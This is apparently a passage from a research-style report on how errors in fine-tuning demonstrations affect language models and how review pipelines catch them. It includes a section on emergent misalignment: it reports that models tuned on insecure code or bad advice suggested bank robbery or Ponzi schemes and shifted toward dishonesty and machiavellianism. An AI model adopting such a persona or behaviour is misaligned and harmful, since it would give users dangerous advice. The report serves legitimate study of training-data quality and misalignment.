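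Comparing each month with the first at this threshold means 11 comparisons a year and a false alarm about every two years, so after one bad month it is worth collecting more anchor responses before retraining the writers.

Splitting the anchors by writer helps to find the cause. In the turnover example, 25 responses come from people who stayed and 25 from newcomers. The newcomers score 1.0 lower, with a standard error of 0.28, which is a clear gap. A decline among those who stayed would suggest fatigue, and a jump for everyone in the week of a guideline revision would suggest that the revision was the cause. The developer should also track length and layout, because scores can hide a change if reviewers apply each month's guidelines. The one-line answer about the Statue of Liberty may score 6 in March and the paragraph 6 in June, so the change appears only in the word count.

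Reviewers' standards can drift too. The researchers' scores for the unchanged idea rose by 0.44, about as much as an anchor test is meant to detect, though on a longer scale. It would be safer for the same reviewers to score old and new anchor responses together, in random order and without dates. The same precaution applies to a model used as a reviewer. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced policy change by telling a judge model to choose the lower of two scores in close cases, and also tests replacing the judge with a smaller model. Either change could lower writers' scores even if their work stayed the same, so the developer should keep the model version and its instructions fixed, or rescore everything after a change.

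### Dating, rewriting or discarding old responses

The simplest precaution is to store the date, the writer and the guideline version with every response. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends recording the guidelines that apply to each item, so that researchers can follow how a task evolves. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a guide based on a workshop of annotation managers at Bloomberg, distinguish updates, which clarify the guidelines, from modifications, which invalidate earlier data. They advise announcing changes in writing with an effective date.

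*Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) says that after a late change, a project has to correct all its earlier data, and *Let Guidelines Guide You* warns against training on datasets that use the same labels under incompatible guidelines. Both are about labelling, where a new definition can make an old label wrong. Demonstrations don't always need correcting after a change. Earlier answers are still good if the change only adds a preference for more context, but if it reverses a policy on medical advice, they teach the model to break the new policy.

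In a rough example with invented prices, a policy change affects 15% of a campaign's 4,000 demonstrations. Replacing all 4,000 at $20 each costs $80,000. Sorting them at $1 each and rewriting the 600 affected ones at $8 each costs $8,800. Deleting the 600 instead of rewriting them saves another $4,800, but leaves the model with fewer examples of the requests that led to the new policy.

Developers can also keep the old responses and give them less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) did this for training on comparisons, using weights that shrink exponentially with age. At a discount of 10% a month, a six-month-old item would count for 53% of a new one. In tests with simulated drift, this clearly beat methods that ignored time, and it did no harm when preferences were stable. However, age is a crude guide for demonstrations. A correct derivative of the sine function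 doesn't go out of date, and if the writers have become tired, the oldest responses are the best. Developers could target the problem more precisely by putting the guideline version in the training prompt and always using the latest version when the model answers users, though it seems nobody has published a test of this on demonstrations.

Rewriting only the affected responses requires finding them. A change in the policy on medical advice is easy to apply if every prompt is labeled for whether it asks for advice. InstructGPT's published figures include this label for the test prompts but not for the demonstrations, so someone would have had to go through all 12,725 training prompts to find the affected ones.

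## How much do bad answers harm the tuned model?

The harm that outdated answers do determines whether it is worth searching 12,725 prompts for them. Researchers usually measure such harm by replacing a known share of good answers with bad ones, tuning a model on each version of the data and comparing the results.

### Wrong answers

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested GPT-4o in coding, finance, health and law. (Jian Ouyang is not the Ouyang of InstructGPT.) Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% had wrong answers. The errors were obvious in some sets and subtle in others, except in coding, where all were obvious. They trained each model for one epoch and asked it up to 100 new questions from its field. Another model graded the answers on a five-point scale from "excellent" to "dangerous".

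After training on 90% obviously wrong financial advice, the model told a student to put all their money into high-risk stocks. After 90% subtly wrong advice, it described municipal bonds as essentially risk-free. The share of answers graded poor or dangerous, for the sets with obvious errors, was:

| Wrong answers in training | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
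| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |

Subtle errors did less damage until they made up most of the data. When 50% of the data was wrong, none of the tuned model's answers in finance, health or law were poor or dangerous. When 75% was wrong, the shares of poor or dangerous answers were 6%, 22% and 10%, and at 90% they were 67%, 84% and 85%.

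The researchers conclude in their abstract that 10% to 25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance in the field, but they call the effects of the same shares insignificant in their results section. The table supports the results section. A model tuned on 10% insecure code gave bad answers no more often than untuned GPT-4o.

At these low shares of wrong data, only the proportion of answers graded excellent clearly fell. With 10% of the data wrong, it dropped from 89% to 16% in finance, from 92% to 42% in health and from 78% to 9% in law. With 25% wrong, it was about the same (14%, 44% and 5%). If the wrong answers had caused the drop, more of them should have made it worse. The tuning itself is the more likely cause, since the correct training answers may have been plainer or shorter than what GPT-4o writes by default. The study did not include a run on entirely correct data, which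 would have tested this. The point marked "100% correct" on its graphs is the untuned model.

GPT-4o answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly before any tuning, so the correct demonstrations could barely improve it. The experiment therefore measures how many wrong answers it takes to make a model worse at a task it can already do. It doesn't measure how much harm 10% wrong answers would do to a model that needs the demonstrations to learn the task.

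The test could also have missed some harm. A model that gave no bad answers to 100 questions could still have a true rate of bad answers as high as 3%. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, and this hides bad advice that it would give only some of the time. That would produce roughly the pattern of damage that stays small until half the training answers are bad and then rises steeply, so users who sample at a higher temperature might see more bad answers than the table shows.

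### Noise in the prompt

Mistakes in the prompt seem to do much less harm than mistakes in the answer. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, garbled the instructions in a set of 122,806 examples and left the answers as they were. They deleted common words such as "the" and "of", added misspellings, or shuffled, deleted, replaced or inserted about a quarter of the words. "Translate the sentence into French", for example, became "Translate sentence French". They garbled none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the instructions, and tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on each version. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On ordinary, ungarbled test prompts, the Llama models scored:

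| Model | Test | Before tuning | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned on garbled instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | MMLU | 65.8 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 64.5 | 63.0 | 66.2 |
| | GSM8K | 56.3 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 70B | MMLU | 75.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 78.3 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| | GSM8K | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.0 |

The only sizeable difference between the last two columns is a 3.2-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard, which looks like chance. The same model scored 66.0 with a quarter of the instructions garbled and 62.7 with half.

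Garbled prompts do so little harm partly because the SFT loss leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write the prompt's typos. The researchers also garbled only the instruction, not the text that came with it, so the model could often infer the task from the rest of the example.

These benchmarks are a weak test of whether the models learned less from the garbled data. Tuning on clean instructions changed the Llama scores by between −1.5 and +3.5 points, so most of each score comes from pretraining. The scores on garbled GSM8K prompts are also hard to interpret. Llama 70B scored 13.7% when a quarter of the test prompts were garbled, 25.4% when half were and 47.5% when all were. Garbling more prompts shouldn't raise the score, and it looks as if the scoring counted only the garbled questions.

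Training on garbled instructions may slightly help users who type carelessly. With every MMLU instruction garbled, Llama 70B scored 72.8% after training on garbled instructions and 71.4% after training on clean ones. But some damage still confuses a model at test time. When the word "correct" in a question about adjective order was changed to "following", the model gave the wrong answer. A campaign can probably leave users' typos in its prompts, but if a writer misreads a prompt, the mistake ends up in the answer, where the model learns it.

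### Noise in the reasoning steps

*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) compares two kinds of error in the steps of a worked answer. Static noise stays where it is, while dynamic noise carries through the rest of the solution. To add 47 and 35, for example, a writer first adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. If the writer mistypes the 12 as 19 but still writes 2 and carries 1, the noise is static and the answer is still 82, which is correct. If the writer believes that 7 and 5 make 13 and writes 3, the noise is dynamic and the answer is 83.

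Havrilla and Iyer generated worked solutions by computer so they could control the errors exactly. They fine-tuned Pythia, a small model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 solutions for each task. The tasks included adding numbers of up to ten digits and finding the median of a list.

Static noise had little effect. The model learned addition perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every solution were random, and failed only at 90%. This may be largely because the correct digit remains the most common one across the examples. If a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the nine others, then with 70% of digits changed, the correct digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one about 8%. With 90% changed, all ten digits appear equally often, so the examples no longer show which one is correct. Havrilla and Iyer also suggest that the model checks each step against several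 earlier ones and so depends less on any single step.

When the researchers trained the model only on final answers, without the steps, accuracy fell in proportion to the share of damaged examples and reached zero when all of them were damaged. The steps therefore help the model learn the method and also protect it against noise.

Missing steps did more harm when the gaps were irregular. Accuracy fell to 60% when about three-quarters of the lines in every addition example were deleted at random. It was 91% when all the lines were deleted, probably because the examples then had the same form again. People who write out solutions also skip different steps, so a shared format may matter for accuracy here.

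Dynamic noise, in which a mistake changes everything after it, was far more destructive than local slips. With errors in every example, the model failed completely on all the tasks once each new number had more than a 50% chance of being wrong. In the median-finding task, it could no longer learn to divide by two reliably once that chance exceeded 30%. Havrilla and Iyer recommend removing solutions with dynamic noise, and say that filtering out those with a moderate number of local slips is less necessary.

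The result comes from a very small model and from methods that its pretraining text rarely spelled out, and Havrilla and Iyer expect larger models to tolerate more noise of every kind. But a large model can still learn to copy wrong solutions if it is trained on nothing else. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, on deliberately wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, and its answers to new problems were about as wrong as those in its training data. The experiment didn't separate local from carried-through errors, so it doesn't test whether that distinction matters in a larger model.

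### Answers from a weaker teacher

Sometimes the model knows more than the people who write its demonstrations, as the comparison with doctors suggested. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this at OpenAI, with a small model in the role of the writer. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The share of the gap that the larger model (the student) recovers is

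$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The harm can be measured by how much of the accuracy gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels is closed by a student trained on the teacher's labels. This share is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if the teacher's mistakes do no harm. In one test with images, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time. The student was right 74.9% of the time when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on the teacher's, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or about 42%.

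On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, GPT-4 trained on answers from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers and more than 40% of the gap when teacher and student were close in ability. On predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. This last task is the closest to judging an assistant's answers, and on it the student learned most of its teacher's errors.

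Burns and colleagues then kept the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the examples where the stronger model was least or most sure. The amount recovered varied widely between these versions. In a simplified experiment on science questions, a student trained on labels with random errors was much more accurate than those labels, but it hardly improved on the teacher when it could easily predict the teacher's errors.

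They also added a sentence to each prompt that gave the teacher's verdict, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, because the student only had to copy the verdict. A careless writer's habitual opening could have a similar effect if it lets the model predict when a mistake is coming.

Larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human teachers, because a model pretrained on human writing may already be good at imitating human mistakes. They also found that students began to copy errors within the first epoch when the gap in ability was large. Accuracy rose and then fell during training.

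*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the experiment with open-weight models, using 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 of the same tasks. It attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions, the student on 60%, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 88%. A student that combines what both know can therefore score higher than either. This suggests that a writer's mistakes do the least harm where the model is strong, and that a writer who knows only what the model knows adds little.

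In these tests, the student learned to choose between two labels, name an object in an image or play one move. None of the tests involved long written answers.

### Bad behaviour outside the field

Wrong answers can also change how a model behaves on subjects that are absent from the training data. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, in work later published in *Nature*. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on code with security holes, and the models then became toxic on ordinary prompts unrelated to code. The effect, which they called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it did not appear when the code was secure or when the insecure code was presented as educational. The educational version had the same kind of faults, so the harm seems to depend on what the answers imply about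 the person giving them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the test in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from car maintenance to mathematics, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any one field made it misaligned in general, but training it on correct answers did not. They defined misalignment as showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

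To find out how much wrong data causes misalignment, the researchers mixed correct and wrong answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. They caution that these percentages are not lower limits, because earlier data-poisoning studies changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

Jian Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test on their models and got lower figures. They asked questions unrelated to the training field and had a model judge which answers were "evil". When half or less of the training data was wrong, the rate of evil answers was zero in every usable case. In finance and law, it was 0% to 9.5% with 75% wrong data and 22.5% to 46.5% with 90%. The finance model recommended pouring water on burning oil. Training on insecure code produced no evil answers at any share of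 bad data, although Betley's group and OpenAI both found an effect when all the code was insecure. The published health figures duplicate the finance figures, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's result on health advice. The use of temperature 0 may partly explain the lower figures.

OpenAI's researchers also examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. One of the 2.1 million features responded to toxic characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In the health and coding mixtures, the feature became more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who tests only the model's answers might therefore miss an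 early sign of misalignment.

This fits the idea that a model infers what kind of author wrote a text. A model trained on 6,000 pieces of bad advice can lower its loss by learning each piece separately, or by giving more weight to the kind of author who gives bad advice. The second change also affects its answers to unrelated questions.

Correct data quickly reversed the change. The misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps on secure code and to 0.5% after 35 steps on good health advice, with four examples per step. Some other bad behaviours did not fully disappear within 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues recommend taking the most care to use correct data near the end of training.

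### Answers the model knows are false

Later work found the same broad change after training on answers that are wrong but harmless. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had a model write wrong answers to questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then make them worse three times. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. Qwen3.6 gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest wrong mathematics answers, and to more than 60% after training on the worst. Its general knowledge hardly changed.

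In all four subjects, the more the model disbelieved the training answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became. After training, it gave wrong answers in its own words but still preferred the true ones in a multiple-choice test. The researchers propose that this internal inconsistency causes the misalignment.

To test this with less extreme data, they taught the model one false fact at a time, for 12 facts taken from recent news. One version of the training data came from instructions to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the fact was true. The second version led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and made the model believe the false fact more strongly. Misalignment was higher for facts where the model still believed the truth more strongly (correlation of 0.96 for the first version, excluding one outlier about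 Pluto).

This supports the inconsistency explanation better than the first experiment does, because the facts are the same in both versions. But the wording differs, and a simple classifier could tell the two datasets apart. The persona explanation is also possible, since a model that asserts things it doesn't believe may have learned to play a dishonest character. The researchers measured changes in the models' internal traits and found the largest shifts in dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (cynical scheming for one's own ends).

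These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's, where subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd or satirical replies, which they counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Also, GPT-4o had written the subtle errors on request, so it probably recognised them as wrong.

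The effect also occurs in a third family of models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The effect varies from question to question, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

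### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different kinds of noise:

| Kind of noise | Share of the data | Model | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong advice or code | 10–25% | GPT-4o | 0–5% of answers poor or dangerous (untuned: 0–4%) | Jian Ouyang and colleagues |
| Obviously wrong advice or code | 90% | GPT-4o | 49–90% of answers poor or dangerous | Jian Ouyang and colleagues |
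| Subtly wrong health advice | 25% | GPT-4o | Mild misalignment outside the field | Wang and colleagues |
| Insecure code | 75% | GPT-4o | Mild misalignment outside the field | Wang and colleagues |
| Wrong mathematics | 100% | Qwen3.6 27B | 4% to over 60% misaligned answers, rising with wrongness | Villegas-Suarez and colleagues |
| Garbled instructions | 25–100% | Llama and Qwen, 7B–72B | Mostly within a point on clean prompts | Alajrami and colleagues |
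| Random digits in the steps | 100% of examples, 70% of digits | Pythia 410M | None on addition | Havrilla and Iyer |
| Errors that carry through | 100% of examples, over half of new numbers | Pythia 410M | Complete failure | Havrilla and Iyer |
| A weaker model's image labels | 43% | Image model | 36% of answers wrong | Burns and colleagues |

The pattern depends mostly on whether the errors are random or systematic. Changed digits differ from one example to the next, so the correct digit remains the most common. The wrong advice in the GPT-4o experiments varies in its facts, but all of it is careless, telling people to skip the doctor, the tax adviser or the safety equipment. The tuned model picks up this carelessness and repeats it in advice about grease fires and scuba diving.

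More examples help only with random errors. When errors are systematic, more data or longer training gives the model more chances to learn them, as the students of the weaker teachers did.

A larger model copies fewer of a weaker teacher's mistakes, but size doesn't seem to prevent the broad change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and GPT-4o is presumably much larger.

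The model's existing knowledge protects its accuracy when wrong answers are a minority, which is probably why GPT-4o did so well with 25% wrong data. But when wrong answers are the majority, the training contradicts that knowledge, and this seems to damage the model's behaviour. Wrong answers about an obscure company's refund policy don't contradict anything in the model's existing knowledge, so a test for misalignment would probably not reveal them.

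### How injected errors differ from people's mistakes

In nearly all of these experiments, the wrong answers came from a program or from a model that the researchers had told to be wrong. Human writers mostly believe what they write, so their mistakes are more like the coherent false story than the instructed lie. They may therefore change the model's character less, though they can still make it less accurate.

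People's mistakes also cluster on hard prompts, whereas most experimenters choose which answers to corrupt without regard to difficulty. If 5% of a campaign's answers are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, correct answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1 at every level of difficulty. If the same errors all fall in the hardest tenth of the prompts, half the answers there are wrong, and GPT-4o's answers had begun to deteriorate at that share. The model's own knowledge is also least likely to correct errors on the hardest prompts.

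A campaign also usually covers many subjects, while the misalignment experiments concentrated the wrong answers in a single field. In comparisons that use real human data, the better answers usually differ in style too, as they did in LIMA's filtered and unfiltered sets, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from quality.

Direct evidence on human-written data is limited but fairly reassuring about misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to misaligned features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful schemes.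 Training on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on synthetic instructions and responses made from the same content did.

That comparison changed both the author and the form of the text, so it can't show which of the two matters. Demonstrations have human authors, like the human text, but consist of instructions and responses, like the synthetic data. If some writers in a campaign paste in chatbot answers, the result would be closer to the synthetic data that caused the harm than if people had written all of it.

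## What do review, audits and rewriting catch, and what do they miss?

Developers can still catch a wrong answer before training, whether a person or a model wrote it. They usually check in stages. Software screens every response, then a reviewer approves it, edits it or sends it back. Sometimes a second reviewer also reads it, and auditors check a random sample of the responses that pass.

### Following one response

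Suppose a writer submits the long paragraph about the Statue of Liberty but misspells the sculptor's name as "Bartoldi" and misdates the dedication to 1868. Software can check the length, spelling and layout, and whether the writer pasted the text in. It may flag the name, but it won't catch the date, because 1868 is a valid year.

A reviewer then reads the paragraph, and *Llama 2* gives Meta's rules for this step. Content managers approved a response only if it fit the earlier dialogue, followed the instructions in the prompt, had no grammatical, spelling or other writing errors, and avoided listed kinds of harmful content, such as help with crimes. If a response needed only small changes to its language, structure or style, they could make them and approve it. If it needed major changes, they rejected it and wrote feedback on how to improve it.

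The wrong date breaks none of these rules. Meta asked its writers to be truthful, but the reviewers' list doesn't include truthfulness. A careful reviewer might look up the date anyway, but one who only works through the list would correct the spelling and approve the paragraph. Correcting the spelling saves time, but the writer may keep misspelling the name, since the paper mentions feedback only for rejected responses.

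A later Meta paper describes a system that sends more work back. In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) explain how auditors, who are more experienced and better paid than the writers, grade each response on several criteria. (Yifan Wang is not the Wang of OpenAI's misalignment experiments.) The platform combines the grades into a score:

$$S = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{g_i}{G_i}$$

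Here *g<sub>i</sub>* is the grade on criterion *i*, *G<sub>i</sub>* the highest possible grade, and *w<sub>i</sub>* the weight of that criterion. If the score is below the researchers' threshold, the platform marks the response "REDO", returns it to the writer with the feedback, and keeps it out of the training data.

The paper's example uses InstructGPT's criteria, with weights of 30% for helpfulness, 30% for truthfulness and 40% for harmlessness. Grades of 3, 2 and 5 out of 5 give a score of 70%. An answer with full marks for helpfulness and harmlessness but the lowest grade for truthfulness would score 76%. With a pass mark of 75%, that answer would go into the training set even if it were completely false. Requiring a minimum grade for truthfulness would prevent this.

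More recent pipelines often have a model check work before human reviewers see it. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues screened every task with models, then had people review each one at least three times, with revisions between reviews. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has a model give feedback on each draft, which the author revises and resubmits until the model accepts it. Two people then review the draft independently. The benchmark's developers can also add recurring problems to the model's review criteria. Both projects produce test tasks, which get more checking per item than would be practical for most demonstrations.

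*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example of human-written demonstrations, from the Polish government's language model project. Professional annotators wrote or adapted 47,295 examples. Many of those they adapted from public datasets were simplistic or wrong, so the annotators corrected them. Later they also talked with early versions of the model and refined its responses before adding them to the data.

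The audit is the last chance to find the wrong date in the paragraph about the statue. InstructGPT had 12,725 training prompts. If auditors check 300 demonstrations chosen at random from a set that size, there is only a 2.4% chance that they will see that paragraph.

### How much each review removes

If a share *e* of the answers is wrong and a reviewer finds and repairs a share *c* of those, a share *e*(1 − *c*) of the answers is still wrong. With 10% wrong answers and a reviewer who catches 60% of them, 4% remain. A second reviewer who catches 60% of the remaining errors would reduce this to 1.6%, but one who catches 20% would leave 3.2%.

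Reviewers also damage good answers. One who believes that Eiffel designed the statue will "correct" a paragraph that credits Bartholdi. If each reviewer spoils a share *s* of the good answers, the error rate after a review is

$$e' = e\,(1 - c) + s\,(1 - e)$$

The table shows what happens if *s* is 2%:

| Reviews | Errors left, no damage | Errors left, 2% of good answers spoiled per review |
|---|---|---|
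| None | 10% | 10% |
| One, catching 60% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Two, the second catching 60% of what is left | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Two, the second catching 20% of what is left | 3.2% | 6.5% |

In the last row, the extra review makes the data worse because it spoils more good answers than it repairs bad ones. Starting from an error rate of 5.8%, another reviewer who spoils 2% of the good answers has to catch more than 32% of the errors to lower the rate. If each reviewer catches 60% of the errors and spoils 2% of the good answers, the error rate would level off at *s*/(*s* + *c*), or 3.2%, however many more people review each answer.

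This assumes that someone repairs the errors that reviewers catch. If the campaign discards those responses instead, 4 errors remain among 94 answers, a rate of 4.3%, and the dataset probably loses more hard prompts than easy ones.

### Why the next reviewer finds less

Two reviewers can work separately and still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose ten of every hundred answers are wrong. Six contain a slip that any reviewer catches 90% of the time, and four repeat a common misconception that any reviewer catches only 15% of the time. On average, the first reviewer catches 5.4 of the slips and 0.6 of the misconceptions, or 60% of the errors. Most of the errors left are misconceptions, so an equally good second reviewer catches only about 26% of what is left.

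For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 475 people from Prolific to use online research to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. A single person's verdict was right 75.1% of the time. With about five and a half ratings per sentence, the majority was right 80.6% of the time. Five people with the same individual accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 90%, so the raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences. They had no particular skill at fact-checking, and professional reviewers might make the same mistakes as each other less often.

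Selection can make writers more alike. In one of the four tests Meta gave candidate writers for *Llama 2*, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with the team's own judgments on more than 26. This selects people who understand the standard, but if the team shares a misconception, the test also favours candidates who have it. If a campaign promotes its best writers to reviewers, the people meant to catch the misconception will share it. The Spider 2.0 team seems to have had this problem with its database queries, because its second round of validation led to few corrections and outside researchers later found many more errors.

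Giving each reviewer a different job works better. *VADE* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds professional tasks for AI agents, in which one review judges a question from what the solver will see and another checks the question, the reference analysis and the scoring rules against one another. In finance, the first review returned 21.2% of the delivered tasks at least once and the second returned 44.5%. Together they returned 56.1%, so about 9.6% of the tasks were returned by both. That is close to the 9.4% expected if the two reviews were independent, which suggests they were finding different faults.

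Experts who read the finished tasks for *VADE* reported a serious fault in 6.5% of those from finance and in one of 50 from law. Fewer questions needed corrections to their requirements when the pipeline wrote them after the reference analysis (1 of 20) than when it wrote them before (5 of 20). These samples are small, but a similar change would take little extra work in a demonstration campaign. For example, a reviewer could answer a factual prompt before reading the writer's response, as GSM8K's contractors did when they re-solved one another's problems.

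### CriticGPT and the "flawless" answers

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is one of the more careful tests of how much human reviewers miss. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors from the same pool reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult reference manuals, and took about 50 minutes per review.

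OpenAI also trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write such reviews. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software library, and some bugs were very hard to find. They describe the contractors as typical of the people who produced ChatGPT's training data, not the best reviewers available.

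The inserted bugs did not obviously favour either human or model reviewers. The contractors who inserted them had to check that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder for models. But they were also harder for people to find than the natural bugs in the comparison, which by definition a person had already caught.

The models were thorough, but they reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and seldom added new ones. Their reviews were more complete than those by people alone and had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own reviews.

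The study's best-known result comes from using CriticGPT to review a large number of answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. McAleese and colleagues count hundreds of errors found this way, mostly in tasks unrelated to code. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

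ChatGPT wrote these answers and people only rated them, so the finding is about what reviewers miss, not how often human writers are wrong. The 24% and the 6% also aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT had flagged a third of all the "flawless" answers, the confirmed problems would make up 8% of them, not much more than the 6% an unaided second reader found. Contractors may also be more likely to agree that an answer has a problem after reading a confident criticism of it.

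The 6% may be the more useful number for a demonstration campaign. It suggests that when one reviewer gives an answer a perfect rating, another would find a serious fault in it roughly one time in seventeen, although some of those cases will be disagreements over the standard.

### Model-assisted review since then

Models have become better at finding errors, but they tend to miss the same ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inserted errors into scientific papers and had several models review them. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors, and all the models together caught 83.3%, so the others found only about 40% of what GPT-5.5 missed. A second reviewer as good as GPT-5.5, but with independent misses, would have raised the total to 92%. Human reviewers differed from the models more than the models differed from each other, concentrating on broader questions about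 the work while the models listed technical faults exhaustively.

False alarms remain common in AI review. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) cites a study in which scientists assessed individual criticisms of papers from Nature journals. The AI reviewers found problems that people had missed, but they were too critical of minor points and largely repeated one another. Combining criticisms from several models would therefore add false alarms faster than it would find new errors.

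A high false-alarm rate matters most when few answers are wrong. Suppose that 4% of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a model flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the good ones. It flags 32 wrong answers and 96 good ones, so only a quarter of its flags are correct. If a person needs 50 minutes to check each answer, checking the 128 flagged answers takes about 107 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 1,000. Checking only the flagged answers is worthwhile if the reviewers can recognise a false alarm. If they edit the 96 good answers just because the model flagged them, they may do more harm than good.

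Jain and colleagues tested how to divide the work of judging sentences between a model and people. The model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed. On its own it was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences, 15% of the total, to people and the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

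Accuracy rose to 91.3% when raters could also see the model's search results and the quotations it had selected. Also showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that included the model's verdict made their ratings worse. A campaign that tests an assistant on new reviewers could therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it difficult to help human judges when the AI system is usually but not always right.

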